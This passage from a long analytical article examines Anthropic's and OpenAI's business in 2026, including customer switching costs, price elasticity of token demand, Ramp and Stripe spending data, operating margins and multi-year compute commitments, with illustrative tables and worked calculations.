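If that account is right, Spellbook moved because its supplier had become a competitor, and it might have done so even if Claude had still been the better model. GPT-6 Astra was a strong model by then, which must have made the decision easier. Anthropic has tried to reassure such customers. Semafor quoted one of its staff, Mohiuddin, as saying, "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor."

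Moving to OpenAI doesn't remove the problem. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of the company's best model set up for legal work. OpenAI offers it to legal software companies such as Harvey and Legora to build on, but also to law firms, which are Spellbook's own customers. Spellbook's best protection is probably its ability to switch model providers again.

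Spellbook's customers had little reason to notice any of this, because they still open Word and click on the same product. Whatever loyalty they have is to Spellbook, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can count on it.

### What ties an ordinary company to an agent

Most companies have no team that tests models. Their staff use an agent directly and, over several months, set up things a rival's agent doesn't have.

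| What the company has set up | What moving to a rival involves |
|---|---|
| Saved instructions, or skills | Copying text and scripts, then testing them on the new model |
| Connectors to files and other software | Signing in again if the rival supports the same standard, otherwise rebuilding |
| Permissions to read data and take actions | A new security and legal review |
| Agents that run on the provider's machines | Rebuilding them elsewhere |
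| Staff habit | Some weeks of slower work |

Saved instructions tie a customer to a provider less than they appear to, because they are mostly plain text that another model can read. Connectors have also become easier to move. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to software tools and data, and OpenAI and Google support it too. A company that has connected its document store to Claude through MCP has done most of the work of connecting it to ChatGPT. Anthropic also lets users import into Claude what another assistant has stored about them. Such a tool helps whichever company is attracting customers at the time, and rivals can copy it.

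Permissions are harder to move, because an agent that can read claims files and issue payments needs approval from people who don't care which model writes better code. Agents that run on the provider's own machines may tie customers to that provider even more strongly. With Claude Managed Agents, which is still in beta, the customer sets the instructions, tools and permissions, while Anthropic runs the agent and stores its progress. A customer who switches to a rival's model therefore also has to replace the system that runs the agent.

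Whether switching costs keep a customer depends on how long the rival's lead lasts. A company that spends *B* a month on a model gains *gBL* by switching to a better one, where *g* is the better model's added value as a fraction of the monthly bill and *L* is the number of months the lead lasts. The company should switch if this gain exceeds the cost of switching. The examples below assume that *g* is 20%.

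| Illustrative customer | Monthly bill | Cost of moving | Gain from a two-month lead | Gain from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer with one provider | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Insurer that already uses both | $100,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Software company with one provider | $2 million | $300,000 | $800,000 | $2.4 million |

The insurer with one provider should wait for Anthropic's next release if a rival's lead would last two months, but switch if it would last six. The other two should switch immediately, even if they expect to switch back when the lead changes again and so have to pay for switching twice.

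In 2026, a provider's lead over its rivals lasted closer to two months than six. GPT-6 Astra came out about eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and Opus 5.5 followed within weeks. Frequent releases therefore help keep ordinary companies from switching, as long as their supplier never stays far behind for long. They do less to keep the largest customers, because the cost of switching usually grows more slowly than a customer's spending. Anthropic relies heavily on large customers, with roughly 1,900 supplying at least 45% of its revenue.

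### The product or the newest model

Anthropic gained business customers in early 2026 even though OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was cheaper and, in Kharazian's words, "arguably better" on certain benchmarks. This suggests that buyers weighed more than price and test scores. According to Code Mastery Centre's *Anthropic's Rise* (2026), a blog post on Ramp's March report, Anthropic reached 24.4% of businesses in the sample in February, after its largest monthly gain since Ramp began keeping track. OpenAI had the largest monthly fall of any model company. Anthropic made these gains while rationing use on every plan because it couldn't meet demand.

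Claude also has users inside companies that make competing models. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that both companies were trying to rely less on outside AI. Their employees had presumably chosen Claude over a free in-house product. But the companies themselves are leaving, or at least trying to, for reasons that a better Claude would not change.

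Anthropic's growth while its models were unpopular is probably the best evidence that the product itself helps keep customers. Anthropic had no well-liked Opus model from the release of Opus 4.7 in April until version 5.5 in the autumn, yet its revenue run rate more than doubled in that time. If customers only followed the best model, it should have done much worse. However, business spending on AI was rising so fast that almost any leading provider would have grown.

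OpenAI's experience is the main evidence that business customers may not stay. It once had the best-known product, the most customers and half of business spending on model APIs, but Anthropic still passed it. Cledara (2026), which tracks companies' software purchases in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States, found that the average OpenAI customer spent $543 a month in April 2025, against $163 for the average Anthropic customer. The two were level by January 2026, and Anthropic was ahead by March. Anthropic's supporters need to explain why its customers will be harder to win away than OpenAI's were. One plausible reason is that agents are more deeply connected to a company's systems, but most of these connections are too new to have been tested.

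Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, and concludes that new models seem to be key to growth. This doesn't prove that customers drop a model as soon as a newer one appears, because growth alone could produce such a high share. Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so 82% of the later figure was spending that had not existed six months before. If all the new spending went to new models and every existing customer stayed on an old one, the share would still be above 80%. Many existing customers surely did upgrade, but the share doesn't show how many.

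Little of the revenue comes from old work. Customers seem to leave existing work with the same provider for months, because moving it takes effort and another model release is always coming soon. Providers can win new work much more easily because there is nothing to move, and this is the work OpenAI gained in the summer. If business spending keeps growing at Anthropic's third-quarter pace of 47%, it will more than double in two quarters. A provider that kept every customer and all their existing work, but won no new work, would then lose more than half its share of spending in six months.

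## Whether usage grows faster than prices fall

If token prices halve, a provider has to sell twice as many tokens to keep its token revenue the same. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Lauricella that Anthropic can make up for falling prices if Claude usage grows faster than prices drop.

Customers respond to a price cut in different ways. Suppose three companies each buy 500 million tokens a month at $2 per million, and the price falls to $1.

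| Illustrative customer | Tokens bought afterwards | Old bill | New bill | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer that summarises each new claim | 500 million | $1,000 | $500 | 0 |
| Retailer with a fixed AI budget | 1 billion | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Software company that finds new work for agents | 1.5 billion | $1,000 | $1,500 | 1.6 |

The last column is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly usage responds to price. For small changes it is the percentage rise in usage divided by the percentage fall in price. For large ones it is better to use logarithms, so that a halving and a doubling cancel out:

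elasticity = ln(new usage / old usage) / ln(old price / new price)

A price cut raises revenue if elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if elasticity is below 1. Revenue can still grow when elasticity is low, but only if customers were going to use many more tokens anyway.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same task. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and its list price is 20% below that of the Opus on sale in July. If Opus 5 had that July price, the rest of the saving came from using about 25% fewer tokens (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). With a 40% lower cost per task, customers would have to give Opus 5.5 about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before.

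### How much the price cuts explain

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without these reductions and discounts, third-quarter revenue would have been $17.56 billion and growth about 52%. So lower prices explain about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth slowed.

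They look more important in dollars. Quarterly revenue rose by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, and $600 million is 42% of that difference. The dollar comparison is arguably fairer, since Anthropic would have needed $28.2 billion in revenue to keep growing at 144%.

The $600 million is also only a rough estimate of the revenue lost to lower prices. If Anthropic calculated it by applying the old prices to the new usage, it assumed that customers would have bought just as many tokens without the price cuts. Some would have bought fewer, so the true loss was probably smaller. But the figure doesn't seem to cover customers who moved from an expensive Claude model to a cheaper one. It also leaves out the April price rises, which had helped the second quarter. Opus 5.5 came out too late to affect much of the third quarter, so most of the effect of its lower price should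 show up in the fourth.

Prices have fallen much further by a broader measure. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* tracks the average effective price businesses pay per million tokens across all models. It fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, so usage had to rise 69% over those months to keep token spending constant. Anthropic's $600 million amounts to a price cut of only 3.4%.

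The effective price can fall without any provider changing its price list. A business pays less per token on average if it moves half its work from Opus to Sonnet, or if its agents reread more stored text, which providers bill at a discount.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

One explanation is that users disliked several Claude models while OpenAI's models improved. OpenAI's revenue supports this. By the earlier estimates, its quarterly revenue rose by at least $1.8 billion more in the third quarter than in the second. This extra growth was larger than Anthropic's shortfall, which suggests that some growth moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's total includes consumer revenue.

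Summer holidays could also plausibly account for some of Anthropic's shortfall, which was about 8% of third-quarter revenue. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) compares them with the December holidays, when usage falls by about 20% for two weeks, reducing the quarter's total by roughly 3%. An August dip would have to be about two and a half times as large to explain the whole shortfall.

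Holidays don't explain the monthly pattern very well either. Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion and its revenue for the full quarter imply growth of only about 4% a month in August and September. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, pointed out that growth should have picked up again in September if holidays had caused the slowdown. It seems to have picked up in October instead. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculates that the run rate rose 14% that month, from about $71 billion to $81 billion. A recovery in October fits the release of Opus 5.5 better than it fits the end of summer holidays.

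Blodget also suggested that Anthropic might have been unable to keep up with demand. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which Rijo reports cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Anthropic buys computing this way when customer demand or its own research requires more than it had arranged, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). A company that was losing customers would have less reason to pay extra for computing. But research may have used much of the added capacity, so the purchases don't show that Anthropic was turning customers away.

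Blodget's suggestion that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models has less support. In September, Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI used the platforms where most would get open-weight models, and those platforms sell closed models too. The extra volume was mostly going to cheaper American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. A few very large customers could still have moved a lot of work to Chinese models without changing the 6.4% much.

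### Company limits on token bills

Many companies spent more on agents than they had planned. Average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported in June that Uber used up its annual Claude Code budget in four months and then capped employees' use. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use after employees ran throwaway tasks to climb it.

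Sam Altman called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 large companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. Most of the companies surveyed still planned to spend more.

These stories date from around the end of the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was growing fastest. Budgets could still have contributed to the later slowdown, since a company that overspends in April may not impose a cap until June. But the stories include no estimate of how much spending the caps prevented.

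Ramp has some evidence of how the limits work. Businesses told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff because it did the job well enough. Frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, fell from 53% of tokens at their August peak to 45% in early September. If a frontier token costs twice as much as a standard one, that shift alone lowers the average price per token by about 5%.

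Companies also bought little of the most expensive model. In its first month on sale, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp concluded that Fable cost more than most businesses would pay for better performance. That may be too strong, because Fable's data storage rules kept some customers away regardless of price. Fable 5.2 now costs 20% less than the previous version, so customers have to use 25% more tokens for Fable to bring in the same revenue.

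Spending caps mostly affect a small group of employees. According to SaaStr, Claude Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who do use it cost roughly 20 times as much, which works out to up to about $1,500 a month each. A monthly cap of $750 would halve the bill for the heaviest users and leave most of their colleagues unaffected.

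A company that caps its spending in dollars and always reaches the cap is like the retailer in the first table. Cheaper tokens let its staff do more, but the provider earns nothing extra.

### What Ramp and Stripe measured

In Kharazian's data from Ramp, business spending on AI rose only 1.65% from September to October 2026, to a new peak. The average price per million tokens fell 21% over about the same month. If both figures cover the same purchases, usage rose about 29% (1.0165/0.79). That would put elasticity at 1.07, close to the 1 that fixed budgets would produce.

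But this calculation assumes that lower prices caused the whole increase in usage. If usage would have risen 10% anyway because companies were adopting agents, the price cut added only 17%, elasticity was about 0.67, and lower prices reduced revenue. Ramp's figures can't show which case is closer to the truth.

Growth had also been weak in the two months before. Ramp has heavily revised its most closely watched series, the median monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of firms.

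| Month in 2026 | First published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400 | $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | About $8,570 |
| September | $9,568 | About $9,360 |
| October | $10,200 | — |

The later figures for August and September come from the percentage changes that Ramp gave with the following month's number. On these figures, spending fell 13% in August and recovered in September to slightly below July's level. The drop and partial recovery look real, but the revisions are larger than some of the monthly changes. July's figure rose by a third after Ramp first published it. Ramp attributed the first part of that revision to late transactions, and it warns that estimates for this small group are volatile.

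The series also doesn't track total spending very closely. In October the median for the top 1% rose 9% while total spending rose less than 2%. The median describes a firm in the middle of the group and gives no extra weight to the largest bills.

Stripe, which processes online payments, tracks payments to nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI (Tedeschi, 2026, *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*). Its index compares the same businesses from one week to the next, adjusts for the season and caps each company at 5% of the total. Over the 13 weeks to 8 November 2026, the index grew at an annual rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier.

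Converting the recent figures to monthly rates makes them easier to compare.

| Measure | Period in 2026 | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, spending on Anthropic tokens | September to October | 0.5% |
| Ramp, all business AI spending | September to October | 1.65% |
| Stripe, payments to AI businesses | 13 weeks to 8 November | 5.0% |
| Anthropic, run rate | End of July to end of October | 7.6% |

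The Stripe index could easily grow faster than Ramp's total without either being wrong. The index covers sellers around the world and includes consumer spending on products such as image generators, while Ramp covers American businesses. The 5% cap also limits how much a slowdown at one very large company can affect the index. Stripe's typical AI business grew 41% in a year, compared with 103% for the total, so growth came disproportionately from larger sellers even in Stripe's data.

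Ramp's and Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. In October, spending on Anthropic tokens rose 0.5% in Ramp's sample, while Anthropic's run rate rose 14% by Ehsan's calculation. The run rate scales up usage charges from the previous 28 days, so both figures cover nearly the same weeks.

The most likely reason is that most of Anthropic's growth came from customers outside Ramp's sample, which leans towards start-ups and technology firms. A company that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, so Ramp may not count the purchase as spending on Anthropic. If customers like Ramp's supplied a third of Anthropic's revenue and their spending grew 0.5%, revenue from all other customers would have had to grow about 21% that month, which is very fast but possible just after a popular release. Ehsan's September figure may also be too low, which would make October's jump look larger than it was.

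All three sources show slower growth than in the spring. Anthropic's run rate rose about 18% a month between late May and the end of July, more than twice the pace since then. The run rate is better evidence of Anthropic's own sales than Ramp's sample because it covers every customer. However, Anthropic calculates it from internal data that nobody outside the company has checked. Ehsan also notes that the prospectus warns of slower growth ahead, possibly much slower.

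### How few firms spend heavily

In July 2026, the top 1% of firms in Ramp's sample spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, as first published. Firms in the top 10% spent $650, and the median firm spent $11.95. The top 1% therefore spent about 620 times as much per employee as the median firm.

The top 1% of firms account for about 80% of the sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If they cut that spending by 10%, revenue from the sample would fall by about 8%, and the other firms would have to increase their combined spending by about 40% to replace it.

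New customers can't fill a gap like that quickly. The share of Ramp's businesses that pay for AI rose by one percentage point in October, or about 850 firms. If each spent as much per employee as the median firm, roughly 600 of them would spend as much as one top-1% firm of the same size. A month's new customers would add about as much as one or two such firms.

The median firm's spending grew about 6% in October. At that pace, it would take five and a half years to reach the $801 per employee that firms in the top 10% spend now. How encouraging this is depends on how much of the gap is temporary. Supporters of coding agents can argue that almost no firms have started using them properly. But a chain of dental practices may never have enough work for agents to spend as much as the venture-backed technology and finance firms that dominate the top 1%.

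Ramp's new figures by department show that spending has spread somewhat beyond programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and their spending was below its summer high. Customer service and support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian thinks companies may be using models to run customer service chatbots, for which a fast and cheap model is often good enough. Such work could add many tokens but little revenue. So far, overall spending hasn't shifted towards cheap models. The share going to the most expensive ones rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October.

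### Looking for unattended agents at weekends

Usage could keep growing quickly even at a small number of firms if agents worked without supervision. A programmer can supervise only so many agents in a working day, but a company could run unsupervised agents overnight and on weekends.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for agents that run around the clock in the weekly pattern of token use at Ramp's customers. Such agents should spread usage more evenly over the week, and perfectly even use would put 14.3% on Sunday. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's 6.5% share of company card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

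The test depends on how much people themselves use AI on Sundays. Let *a* be the share of tokens that unattended agents use, spread evenly over the week, and *h* the share of people's own use that falls on a Sunday. Sunday's share of all tokens is then

*a*/7 + (1 − *a*)*h*

| Assumed Sunday share of people's own use (*h*) | Unattended share, late 2025 | Unattended share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
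| 6.5% | 42% | About 0% |
| 4% | 56% | 22% |
| 2% | 63% | 35% |

Every row implies that unattended use collapsed in a year when agents became much more capable, which is hard to believe. More likely, the users changed. Many early users were probably developers at start-ups who worked at weekends, and office staff who don't work at weekends have since joined them. If *h* fell from 9% to 2% for that reason, the unattended share would have risen from 15% to 35% even though Sunday's share fell.

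Unattended agents can also follow a weekday schedule. A customer service agent runs when customers write, and an agent that checks new code runs mostly when programmers submit it. A job that a developer starts on Friday evening may finish before Saturday. Even though Sunday's share of use fell, the number of tokens used on Sundays rose if total use grew by more than 56% over the period.

Even so, the result is evidence against the expectation that agents will write software around the clock without supervision. If that were already common among Ramp's technology-heavy customers, some of it should show up on Sundays. For now, growth in usage probably depends on employees running more agents at once and giving them longer tasks, and employers can limit both. Hourly figures would make a better test than daily ones, since few employees supervise agents overnight.

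## Whether the revenue covers the cost of computing

When customers use more tokens, a provider needs more computers. Its revenue has to cover four main costs. Running models for paying customers costs money with each use. Running them for free users also costs money and brings in only a little advertising revenue. Training a new model costs the same however many people buy it. The fourth cost is staff, whom Anthropic and OpenAI both pay partly in shares.

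Whether a loss can lead to lasting market share depends on which of these costs causes it. If a provider charges $1 for tokens that cost $1.50 to produce, it can win customers while investors cover the other 50 cents, but many will leave when the price goes up, so its market share may not last. If the tokens instead cost 35 cents and the provider also spends $6 billion a quarter on training, it loses $2.75 billion on quarterly sales of $5 billion but makes $0.5 billion on sales of $10 billion. An early loss of this second kind can lead to a lasting position, as long as competition doesn't push up the training budget as fast as sales grow.

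### The third quarter of 2026

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to documents described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted figure leaves out certain costs, including $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including that pay brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion, the figure the *Financial Times* reported.

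Anthropic left out $1.07 billion of stock pay and $1.96 billion of non-cash charitable contributions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The contributions come from a programme that matches employees' donations.

| Operating result, July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | $2.46 billion profit (15%) | $10.9 billion loss (−109%) |
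| After stock pay, before donations | $1.39 billion profit (8%) | $13.5 billion loss (−135%) |
| After both | $0.57 billion loss (−3%) | $13.5 billion loss (−135%) |

Comparing Anthropic's 15% with OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss would be misleading, because only the loss includes stock pay. The middle row is probably the fairest comparison. Stock pay is a real cost, since staff would want more cash without it and new shares dilute existing owners. Donations have less to do with whether selling tokens is profitable. Anthropic's stock pay will grow, because at the end of September the company had yet to record $32.3 billion of expense for shares it had promised to employees.

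In all, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the quarter and Anthropic $17.5 billion. Their operating results differed by $12.9 billion, of which $7 billion came from Anthropic's higher revenue and $6 billion from OpenAI's higher costs.

Neither company made much on its growth that quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its adjusted costs by $5.2 billion, so it kept about 4 cents of each additional dollar. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by $4.1 billion. Its margin improved from −150% to −109%, but it spent $1.24 more for every dollar of revenue it added. Some of that spending was for future products, so OpenAI didn't necessarily sell tokens below cost. Still, Bloomberg credited part of OpenAI's renewed growth to aggressive price cuts, and customers who came for the lower prices may leave if prices rise.

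### Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was about 40 times its operating loss. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends Anthropic $1 billion under a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value. The note is now worth about $3 billion, and under accounting rules Anthropic may have to record the extra $2 billion as a loss. This loss grows as Anthropic's valuation rises. Anthropic pays no cash because it will settle the note in shares, but the other shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

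财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an adjusted net profit of $3.17 billion, which excludes these revaluations, stock pay and donations. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older notes that could not convert into shares because its stake would have exceeded a 12% cap. Anthropic has to repay them in cash unless Amazon chooses to deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic.

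### Revenue per dollar of computing

The early quarter in the next table comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the 2026 figures from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
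| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The ratio rose until the summer because Anthropic had arranged capacity in advance and customers used it. In the third quarter the company ran short of capacity, and expensive short-term contracts made up $5.0 billion of its computing costs, just over half of the total. Anthropic doesn't say how much more these contracts cost than long-term ones. If the premium was 50%, long-term contracts for the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion, and the ratio would have been $2.07. A premium of that size could explain the whole decline in the ratio without any fall in what customers pay.

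According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace the expensive capacity with its own dedicated infrastructure as it comes online. If margins don't recover by the second half of 2027, lower token prices will be a more likely cause than the shortage.

Reporting revenue gross slightly overstates the ratio of revenue to computing costs. If Anthropic had deducted a 16% cloud fee from half its sales, its revenue would have been about $1.58 per dollar spent on computing.

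OpenAI's payments to Microsoft give a rough measure of its computing costs. The company's 2025 accounts, made public by the writer Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore received less than 80 cents in revenue for each dollar it paid Microsoft that year. If it paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as dasTECHNO reported, that figure had risen to $1. These payments include Microsoft's 20% revenue share as well as computing, but exclude what OpenAI pays its other suppliers.

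### What it costs to serve a paying customer

Press estimates of Anthropic's serving costs differ widely. Kahn puts the cost of the tokens Anthropic served to customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. In June, PitchBook estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44% (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product), which implies a cost of about 56 cents per dollar of revenue.

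Zinner gives the prospectus total for all computing costs as 55% of first-half revenue, or about $8.9 billion. PitchBook's figure of 56 cents per dollar of revenue is almost the same. The firm worked from data on computing, so it may have counted training as a cost of serving customers.

Kahn's other figure, $9.7 billion spent on computing and infrastructure for research and development, is also doubtful because it exceeds Anthropic's total spending on computing. It probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs. If the $2.4 billion is right, about $6.5 billion of the computing spending went to training, research and any free use that Anthropic books elsewhere, for example as marketing.

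By Kahn's figure, Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue before it pays for research, so it is not selling tokens below cost to win business. Rolfes estimates that running a frontier model costs about $7 per million output tokens, which implies a lower but still healthy margin on Opus.

Anthropic could not keep earning that margin for long without training new models, because most of its revenue comes from recent ones. Training is therefore more like a running cost than a one-time investment.

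### What free users and heavy subscribers cost

OpenAI does not publish what its free users cost, but it would spend roughly $1.4 billion a quarter on them, assuming each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion non-paying weekly users sends 20 messages a week, with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per message. At Rolfes's $7 per million output tokens, and a fifth of that for input, each message costs about half a cent and each user about $5.10 a year, for a total of $5.6 billion a year. A small model that costs a tenth as much to run would reduce this to $0.14 billion a quarter.

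Advertising at the pre-holiday rate of $1.80 per non-paying user would cover the small model's computing cost of 51 cents but not the frontier model's $5.10. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to serve free users with small models, even if they get worse answers. Long reasoning and image generation could make the real cost several times higher than in this example.

Even so, free users are unlikely to be the main cause of OpenAI's losses. To account for the whole $13.5 billion, each would have to cost OpenAI about $4 a month, half the price of the $8 plan. At a cost of $1.4 billion a quarter, they account for about a tenth of the difference between the two companies' operating results.

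Subscribers can also cost more than they pay. The developer in the earlier example, who gives an agent ten tasks a day, uses $388 of tokens a month at list price. If serving costs 35% of list price, that usage costs the provider about $136. The provider keeps $64 on a $200 plan but loses $116 on a $20 plan. If every other $20 subscriber costs $5 a month to serve, the $20 plan breaks even when about one subscriber in nine is this heavy a user.

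Usage limits determine how many subscribers can reach that level. OpenAI loosened its limits in the summer to attract Codex users, so it probably took on more of this cost than its rival. But a heavy subscriber's employer may later switch to usage billing, which would make the early loss a marketing expense.

Anthropic's past suggests that having business customers isn't enough to make a provider profitable. It was already selling mainly to businesses in the first half of 2025, when its adjusted margin was −159%, according to Parekh. Over the following year, its revenue grew 14-fold while its computing costs grew about fourfold. OpenAI's adjusted margin was −150% in the second quarter of 2026.

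The type of customer probably mattered most during that growth, since usage bills can rise much faster than subscription fees. OpenAI's higher costs have more to do with its own choices. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) lists the main causes of its cash burn as its large computing contracts and its hardware work, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

### What the two companies have promised to pay

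On 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in compute commitments and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months of the end of September. Eight days later it raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

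Anthropic owns very little of this capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so Anthropic will have to keep paying for electricity long after the first chips are out of date.

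The largest named contracts vary widely in how binding they are. The cloud minimums below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the Broadcom figure from Parekh, and the other terms from Zinner.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
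| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (leases of Google's chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | — |

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI expected its computing contracts to cost about $750 billion by 2030, according to 杨. 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026) gives the same total but an earlier end date, the end of 2029. The total is 15 times OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion. Anthropic's commitments through 2030, about $452 billion, are less than six times its October run rate. OpenAI's total may include spending that it can still cancel, so its obligation could be smaller.

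### If revenue stood still

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave or spend less at short notice, but its largest suppliers can demand payment for years.

Anthropic's adjusted costs other than computing were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.5 billion a year. If they stay at that level, and Anthropic's only computing costs over the 12 months to September 2027 are the $70.7 billion of committed payments, the two will total about $89.2 billion for that period.

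| Illustrative year | Revenue | Computing | Other adjusted costs | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter repeated four times | $67.8 billion | $39.5 billion | $18.5 billion | $9.9 billion profit | 15% |
| Revenue stuck at October's run rate | $81.0 billion | $70.7 billion | $18.5 billion | $8.2 billion loss | −10% |
| Break-even | $89.2 billion | $70.7 billion | $18.5 billion | Nil | 0% |
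| Revenue keeps growing | $120.0 billion | $70.7 billion | $18.5 billion | $30.8 billion profit | 26% |

Without growth, the margin would fall by 25 percentage points in a year, even if no customers left. But Anthropic would break even if its average revenue were only 10% above October's run rate. At its recent growth of 7.6% a month, revenue would reach that level before the end of December.

The example is crude because payments do not always become expenses in the same year, and other costs will rise as Anthropic hires people and pays more in cloud fees. Anthropic may also need more computing than it has committed to buy, as it did in the summer.

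The required revenue then rises. Commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 total about $381 billion, or $117 billion a year. With other costs unchanged, Anthropic would need to average about $136 billion of revenue a year, two-thirds above October's run rate. That increase is modest for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, but it would be hard to achieve if token prices fall faster than usage grows.

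### Cash in hand

Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. According to 中财网, it then raised $81.3 billion in its share listing and $26 billion in a private sale. The total is about $239 billion, but some of the listing money may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed them to sell shares too.

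If revenue stayed at $81 billion until the end of 2030, the losses in this example would add up to about $186 billion. Anthropic could cover them and still have roughly $53 billion. But in October it also expected to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional Google-designed chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of commitments. Those payments could exceed the remaining cash. A provider whose sales had been flat for four years would probably also lose customers.

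Suppliers have promised Anthropic further financing, but some of it may be unavailable when Anthropic most needs it. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion more by 2030, and can defer part of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's additional $15 billion depends on how much computing capacity is in place, so weak sales would affect it less directly.

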